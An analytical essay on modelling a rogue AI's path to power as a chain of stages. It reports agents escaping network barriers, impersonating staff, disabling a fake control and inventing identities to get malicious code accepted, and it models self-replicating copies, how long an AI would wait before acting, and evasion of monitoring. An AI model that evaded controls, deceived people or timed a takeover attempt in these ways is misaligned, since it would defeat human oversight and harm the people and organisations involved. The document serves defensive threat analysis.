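Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the sequence of events, based on the two organisations' accounts.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching the live website for administrators' credentials and private test logs. Epoch AI noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its employees. Within three hours, Epoch AI had received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its staff, and a decoy it had placed on the site had received 36,411 requests. Investigators later found more than 200 attempts to access the logs. Trajectory Labs discovered all this by reading the agents' transcripts and warned Epoch AI the next morning.

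The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and reached the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked the route they had used, and an agent found another. A stricter barrier then stopped direct connections, but an agent still retrieved public pages through an outside service.

The agents also used a shared software store as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done. In one case, an agent posted a technique that worked against a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another agent used it to obtain credentials and complete the task. In terms of the calculation above, the second agent started with a stage already completed through the first agent's attempts.

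From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and again impersonated people. Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments with no network, where a fake control appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended its tests on 2 November.

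Since Trajectory Labs had ordered the agents to keep going, their persistence is weak evidence that a model would do so unprompted. The case is better evidence about the defences. Three barriers in a row failed to keep the agents away from the real site, and each block gave them a reason to look for another route. But they never got the private data, and their thousands of conspicuous requests gave Epoch AI a detailed record of what they were looking for.

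The campaign also continued after the first detection, because people decided to run the test again. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs acknowledged that it should have asked for Epoch AI's permission beforehand and that it had too few protections. It now recommends strict isolation for such tests, even those unrelated to cybersecurity.

### What defenders keep

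Defenders also carry things over from one campaign to the next. They may keep evidence, repairs, better-trained models and stronger political will to act.

Evidence can last much longer than the agents that produced it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a web security service for traces of agents. They found activity going back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest incidents then known, and linked at least some of it to agents previously attributed to OpenAI. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The traces had been public for up to six months by then, so they could help an investigation but were found too late for anyone to respond to the activity.

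Companies are slow to share their evidence. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents that the company Manifold Security collected, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Until disclosure, other companies can't check whether they have the same weakness. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% named the exact model and version.

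Repairs last, but each may close only one route. OpenAI closed the route its agents had used in early July, and about two days later the agents escaped again through what OpenAI describes as a separate, previously unknown flaw. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

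Retraining could do more, because it changes what the next model tries to do. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes Anthropic's review of the July case in which Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code accepted. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. Anthropic's own assessment is that its newer models are less likely to do such things.

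Retraining also works only on models the developer still controls. An exfiltrated copy keeps whatever goals it had, so the defender loses one of its main ways of learning from a failure.

Political will is the least predictable of the four. In Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, one of METR's investigators says of the Hugging Face attack, "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." OpenAI has said it will slow capabilities work when its safeguards need time to catch up, and in September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour. But by 1 December, AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A warning can lead to a pause of a few weeks or months without changing what developers do afterwards.

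### When each detection makes the next campaign harder

The calculations so far assume that the AI's chances never change. Suppose the AI can repeat a stage after every silent failure and that detection sends it back to the start. Its first campaign then has a 17.5% chance of completing all five stages, as before, and otherwise ends in detection. The table shows what happens if each detection lowers the success probability p at every stage in later campaigns.

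| Effect of each detection | Chance of completing the chain within ten campaigns | Chance of ever completing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% |
| p falls by a tenth | 60% | 63% |
| p halves | 22% | 22% |

An AI that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually if defenders learn nothing, but it may never succeed if they improve even slightly after every detection. When each detection halves p, nearly all of the danger comes from the first two campaigns, which have 17.5% and 4.8% chances of success.

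This depends on defenders continuing to improve. If they halved p twice and then stopped, each later campaign would still have a 0.7% chance of success, and the AI would need about 135 more campaigns on average. That may be too many for an AI that has to start from nothing each time, but it is not many for one that can run hundreds of agents at once.

The AI may learn from a detection too. Suppose it finds out where one of the alarms is, which halves the detection probability d from 20% to 10%, and the defenders change nothing. Its chance of success in the next campaign rises from 17.5% to 43%. If the defenders also halve p, it rises only to 21%. Halving both d and p therefore favours the AI in this example, for the same reason that doubling d helped the defender more than halving p.

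What an alarm reveals to the agent therefore matters. An agent that sees an explicit refusal learns that it has hit a control, whereas Epoch AI's decoy let the agents keep sending requests that achieved nothing. Agents could also learn from records of earlier runs, so developers have reason to keep those records from them, although staff need them to investigate.

### Could anyone shut down a population of copies?

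More copies make a rogue AI easier to notice and harder to remove. Suppose it has ten, and defenders have a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

but the chance that they find all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. On average they find three, and seven survive. To have an even chance of finding all ten, they would need a 93% chance of finding each.

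If the AI only needs to survive, ten copies make that almost certain. But if its plan fails once anyone knows about it, ten copies are much worse than one, which would have a 70% chance of staying hidden.

Finding one copy could help the defenders find the others, because the copies are unlikely to be fully independent. One copy might reveal the account that pays for the others or the addresses they use to communicate. If finding the first copy raised the chance of finding each of the other nine to 90%, the defenders would have a 39% chance of finding all nine.

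In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR found no decisive barrier to a much larger population of rogue agents. It proposed that the agents might spread across many small, hidden computing clusters. After consulting experts, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these clusters from the authorities if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) starts later, with an AI that has already spread around the world. It examines three responses: setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. None is certain to work, and the first two would badly harm society.

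Both analyses came before the replication tests of May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes from those tests that defenders can't contain a self-replicating agent at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled". When the researchers ended the experiment, the last copy in the longest chain could still have attacked more machines, though nobody had tried to remove it.

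The same paper describes how developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require stronger safeguards, then dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

Defenders do need to disable every copy in the end, but they don't have to find them all at once. They need to remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. Suppose each copy has a 4% chance a day of making another and a 2% chance of discovery and removal. Starting from one copy, the next event is then a removal one time in three and a new copy two times in three. If q is the chance that the descendants of one copy eventually all disappear,

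q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

because two copies disappear only if both their lines do. The relevant solution is 1/2, which is the removal rate divided by the copying rate. For ten independent copies, the chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

If the defenders could raise the removal rate to 5% a day, above the copying rate, the population would be certain to die out, but the average number of copies would take more than seven months to fall from ten to one. During that time, the surviving copies could still try to pass later stages. Dormant backups would be a further problem because they are hard to notice: a stored file uses no chips and sends no traffic.

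Nobody has measured either rate outside a test, and both depend heavily on the model. A frontier model would probably spread slowly because each copy needs many chips, while a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B needs only one. The most capable models would therefore be the easiest to shut down, at least until smaller models can do the same things.

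## When does a chain of stages misdescribe how an AI would gain power?

A chain of stages suits an AI that has to escape from its developer and gather resources while people try to stop it. It is misleading if the AI can get what it needs without escaping, gains influence without breaking any rules, or waits until it is almost sure to succeed. It works worst when many AI systems help to build their successors, because the danger grows gradually and there is no single takeover attempt for people to stop.

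### An AI that never leaves

Most lists of stages include exfiltration, but an AI deployed inside its developer may not need to escape, because it already runs on the developer's chips. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Prioritizing threats for AI control* that a rogue AI running unmonitored there could be substantially more dangerous than an escaped copy, because it would have more compute and could interfere with the company's own work. In the five-stage example with unlimited attempts, an AI that could skip two stages would succeed 35% of the time instead of 17.5%. Better protection for the weights would not slow down an AI that stays inside, since it never tries to take them.

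Security specialists made the same complaint about the original kill chain. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy's 2013 talk on insider threats at the FBI. Reidy thought the chain was excellent for external attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* objects that the model is all about malicious software, and that today's attackers do most of their work between its last two phases, command and control and actions on objectives. Insiders start between those two phases, and a rogue AI would too.

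The best reply is that these critics found fault with only one particular chain, and an insider also has to do some things before others. Dark Reading's *Reactive or Proactive?* agrees that the classic model doesn't fit insiders, but points out that security teams have other models for them. For an AI that stays inside the company, the stages might be starting to run without the developer's knowledge, staying hidden, and using its position to gain power outside.

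METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides some evidence on the first two. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether agents there could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. Agents were therefore much more likely to be able to start a rogue deployment than to sustain one, and a staged model represents this kind of difference well.

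The assessment has weaknesses. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and METR let them redact non-public information. The assessment also predates GPT-6 Astra, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

Staying inside carries a serious risk for the AI because the developer can still switch it off. If the chance of discovery were 2% a day, as for the hidden copy in the earlier example, an AI that needed six months would have only about a 3% chance of remaining hidden. A staged model should therefore treat escaping and staying as two branches, each with its own stages.

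### Power gained without breaking a rule

People might also give an AI system influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way even if no AI system ever seeks power.

The argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people. People partly bring this about deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but much of it happens because the system needs people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so firms depend on people as customers and workers. Governments depend on people's taxes.

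If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues add that each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and culture.

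People might still be rich at the end of this process but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet basic needs.

A chain of stages is a poor model when someone with the authority to do so approves every purchase and delegated decision, because there is no unauthorised act to detect. Setting the detection probability d to zero in the formula for repeated attempts gives a success rate of 100% at every stage, however hard the stage is. That is clearly wrong, since competitors, voters or a change in the law could still stop the process. The formula doesn't account for opposition to something that was visible all along.

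*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents, with no single agent causing a single defining event. The paper still draws it as a flowchart, in which more capable AI leads to wider use, wider use costs people their jobs, and people without jobs can't afford what they need. The steps can be listed in order, but there is no attacker whose attempts might fail. According to the paper, protection comes from how society manages AI's integration and supports the people it displaces.

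The best reply comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which has little precedent. In the scenarios he examined, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes things worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it, perhaps long before AI could do most jobs. Just as the belief that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, expectations about AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

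Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but argue that people may notice and still fail to coordinate because they are losing the economic power they would need. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will object while firms and governments still need them. Jedlička's historical analogies make it likely that many people would object, but they don't show that the objectors would win. He expects conflict to make the future less predictable rather than safer.

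Public opposition can therefore provide some of the detection in a staged model, but only if somebody measures how much influence people still have, since an alarm for unauthorised access would never go off.

### An AI that waits for the right moment

So far the decision to begin has been one more stage with its own probability. But an AI that understood its situation could choose when to begin. Suppose its chance of completing a campaign starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a week, because people rely on it more and give it more access. If it tried every week and could always try again after a failure, there would be about a 50% chance that defenders saw at least 11 failures before the first success. If it waited until its chance reached 90%, they would see no attempts for 90 weeks, then one that would probably succeed.

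If the threshold argument is right, defenders could learn much less from early failures than they hope, because a long record without any attempts would be equally consistent with an AI that never intends to try to gain power and with one that is waiting.

Average success rates are also misleading when an AI can wait for a good opportunity, much as they were when capability varied in the earlier calculation. If an AI begins a campaign only when it has an 80% chance of success, an average that includes situations with a 5% chance understates the risk.

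The counter-argument is that waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developer might retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with a model that wants something else. Suppose this could happen at any time, with the same risk each week, and that the AI can expect to last T weeks on average. The chance that it is still there after t weeks is e^(−t/T). If it plans to act in week t, its overall chance of success is

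(t/100) × e^(−t/T)

This is highest when t equals T, so the best time to act is after as many weeks as the AI can expect to last.

| Average time before replacement | Chance of success when the AI acts | Chance that it lasts that long and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 20% | 7% |
| 50 weeks | 50% | 18% |
| 100 weeks | 100% | 37% |

The research group EleutherAI estimates that major new models come out about every six months. If each release replaced the previous model, an AI in this example would do best to act when it had about a 26% chance of success. Roughly three in four such attempts would fail and give defenders a warning, but the rest would result in a takeover.

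Whether the AI waits or acts early depends on what it wants. If it expects its successors to share its goals, it loses little by being replaced, so it can wait. It also has reason to wait if it is already doing reasonably well and a failed attempt would end that. An AI that overestimates its chances of success would act sooner. With thousands of copies running, a few might act early even if waiting were the better plan.

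Nobody has direct evidence about which consideration would prevail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as soon as they found an opening, but they were trying to pass a test, which gave them no reason to wait for months. A chain can still be useful despite the threshold argument, but the argument does mean that the decision to begin can't have a fixed probability and that there may be few failures before a serious attempt.

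### Many systems at once

Developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation of AI. If some of that work makes future systems harder to oversee and nobody notices, the problem can grow without any system attempting a takeover. In 2026, EleutherAI published David Johnston's mathematical model of this process, which he developed with substantial help from AI models.

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce more systems that do the same. The model divides labour by task, so a single AI system can contribute to both pools. EleutherAI's central estimate is that 5% of the labour is uncooperative at the start.

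Four things then determine how the uncooperative share changes:

- Leakage is uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI produce by accident, through oversights or because they don't understand the systems well enough. The central rate is 6.2% of what they produce. Nothing leaks the other way.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself. The central assumption is that it does so exactly as well as cooperative labour.
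- Monitoring is the stock of methods for finding and fixing misbehaviour. People and cooperative AI add to it.
- Evasion is everything that hides misbehaviour. Uncooperative AI adds to it deliberately, and it also grows by itself as systems become larger and harder to follow.

Developers can see a fraction m/(m + e) of the misbehaviour, where m is the stock of monitoring and e is the stock of evasion. This fraction starts at 50%, but fixing takes time, so only about 28% of the misbehaviour is both seen and fixed.

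Human labour is five times as important as AI labour at the start, but it stays constant while AI labour grows, so eventually it hardly matters. The uncooperative share then settles at about 25%. EleutherAI's equations show why it stays there. Take 100 units of AI labour, of which 75 are cooperative and 25 uncooperative:

1. The cooperative labour accidentally produces 75 × 0.062, or 4.7 units of uncooperative labour, and the uncooperative labour produces 25 more, for a total of 29.7.
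2. By this point evasion has grown, so developers see only about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed about 19%. This catches 5.6 of the 29.7 units and leaves 24.
3. Some of what they catch becomes cooperative labour after retraining, but 70% of it is lost, for example when a filter blocks the output. Total production is therefore about 96 units.
4. The new uncooperative share is 24/96, or 25%, the same as before.

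The share rises gradually. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk, when AI labour is about ten times as important as human labour. Nothing special happens at that point, or when AI labour overtakes human labour. EleutherAI concludes that people keep or lose control over a long process that they have to manage throughout, not at a single handover.

A chain can't show this, because the analyst supplies d, the chance of detection, as a number. Here, the chance of noticing misbehaviour depends on how much uncooperative AI there has already been. Detection also removes only some of the uncooperative labour, so the campaign continues as the rest reproduces.

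EleutherAI also used the model to estimate how much warning there would be, running it many times with values drawn from wide ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run in 35% of cases. That figure rose to 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour drew level with human labour, and fell to 29% if it was higher. But for every path with a good outcome, there was one with a bad outcome and almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a clean record could never prove safety.

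### How much weight can the 25% bear?

The 25% figure is not the chance of a takeover or the share of AI systems plotting one. EleutherAI designed the model for cases where cooperative labour far exceeds uncooperative labour, and considers it less informative once the uncooperative share passes 10%. The headline result is therefore outside the range where the model works best. The result also assumes that developers and governments never change their safety spending in response to what they see.

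The inputs are also weakly supported. EleutherAI assumed that developers can see 50% of misbehaviour, but considered anything from 30% to 90% plausible. It also assumed that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, and says it has no strong reason to prefer a factor of two to a factor of ten. The assumption about self-propagation rests on general arguments, since today's misbehaviour is mostly ineffective at reproducing itself.

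The model treats all misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself, because EleutherAI expects that to become more common. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI's plain-language version, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, warns that small changes for the worse tip the model into a full takeover. Tripling the monitoring effort would keep the share below 10%, but that estimate relies on the same inputs.

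An average can also miss the most dangerous behaviour. EleutherAI acknowledges that uncooperative AI might succeed while misbehaving only very rarely. If one system steals its own weights and every other system behaves perfectly, the uncooperative share barely changes, so a chain of stages describes that case much better.

The two approaches can be combined by using the population model to estimate the detection probability and the chain to calculate a single AI's chance of completing every stage. In EleutherAI's central case, the fraction of misbehaviour that developers can see falls from 50% to about 34%. If d in the five-stage example fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 13.5%, a single AI's chance of completing the chain with unlimited attempts would rise from 17.5% to 31%.

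### Choosing the right description

A simple chain of stages works only if the AI has a goal, can't avoid certain steps, and takes actions that somebody could recognise as unauthorised. The more of these conditions are missing, the more the analyst has to change the model.

| Scenario | Suitable description |
|---|---|
| An AI with secret weights makes one attempt to escape and gather resources | A simple chain |
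| An AI can either escape or stay hidden inside its developer | A chain with a branch for each route |
| An AI tries again after failures and keeps some of what it gained | A chain with loops, in which the AI can repeat a stage or fall back to an earlier one |
| An AI waits until it has a good chance | A chain in which the decision to begin depends on the odds of the later stages |
| Many AI systems shape their successors or make copies of themselves | A model of growth and removal, with a chain for what any one system could do |
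| People and institutions lawfully hand over decisions to AI | No chain; measures of how much influence people still have, and of whether they can take decisions back |

A Markov chain can include moves backwards, so a chain of stages can represent repetition by adding loops. Repetition alone is therefore not a reason to abandon the chain. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber kill chain is outdated says Carbon Black*, a representative of the security company says that attackers now repeat and recombine their methods, and proposes replacing the chain with a loop of three phases.

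A real case might fit more than one row of the table. For example, a company could lawfully hand most of its monitoring over to AI systems over several years, and one of those systems could then try to escape. The escape would still be a chain of stages, but the handover would have lowered d before the first stage began.
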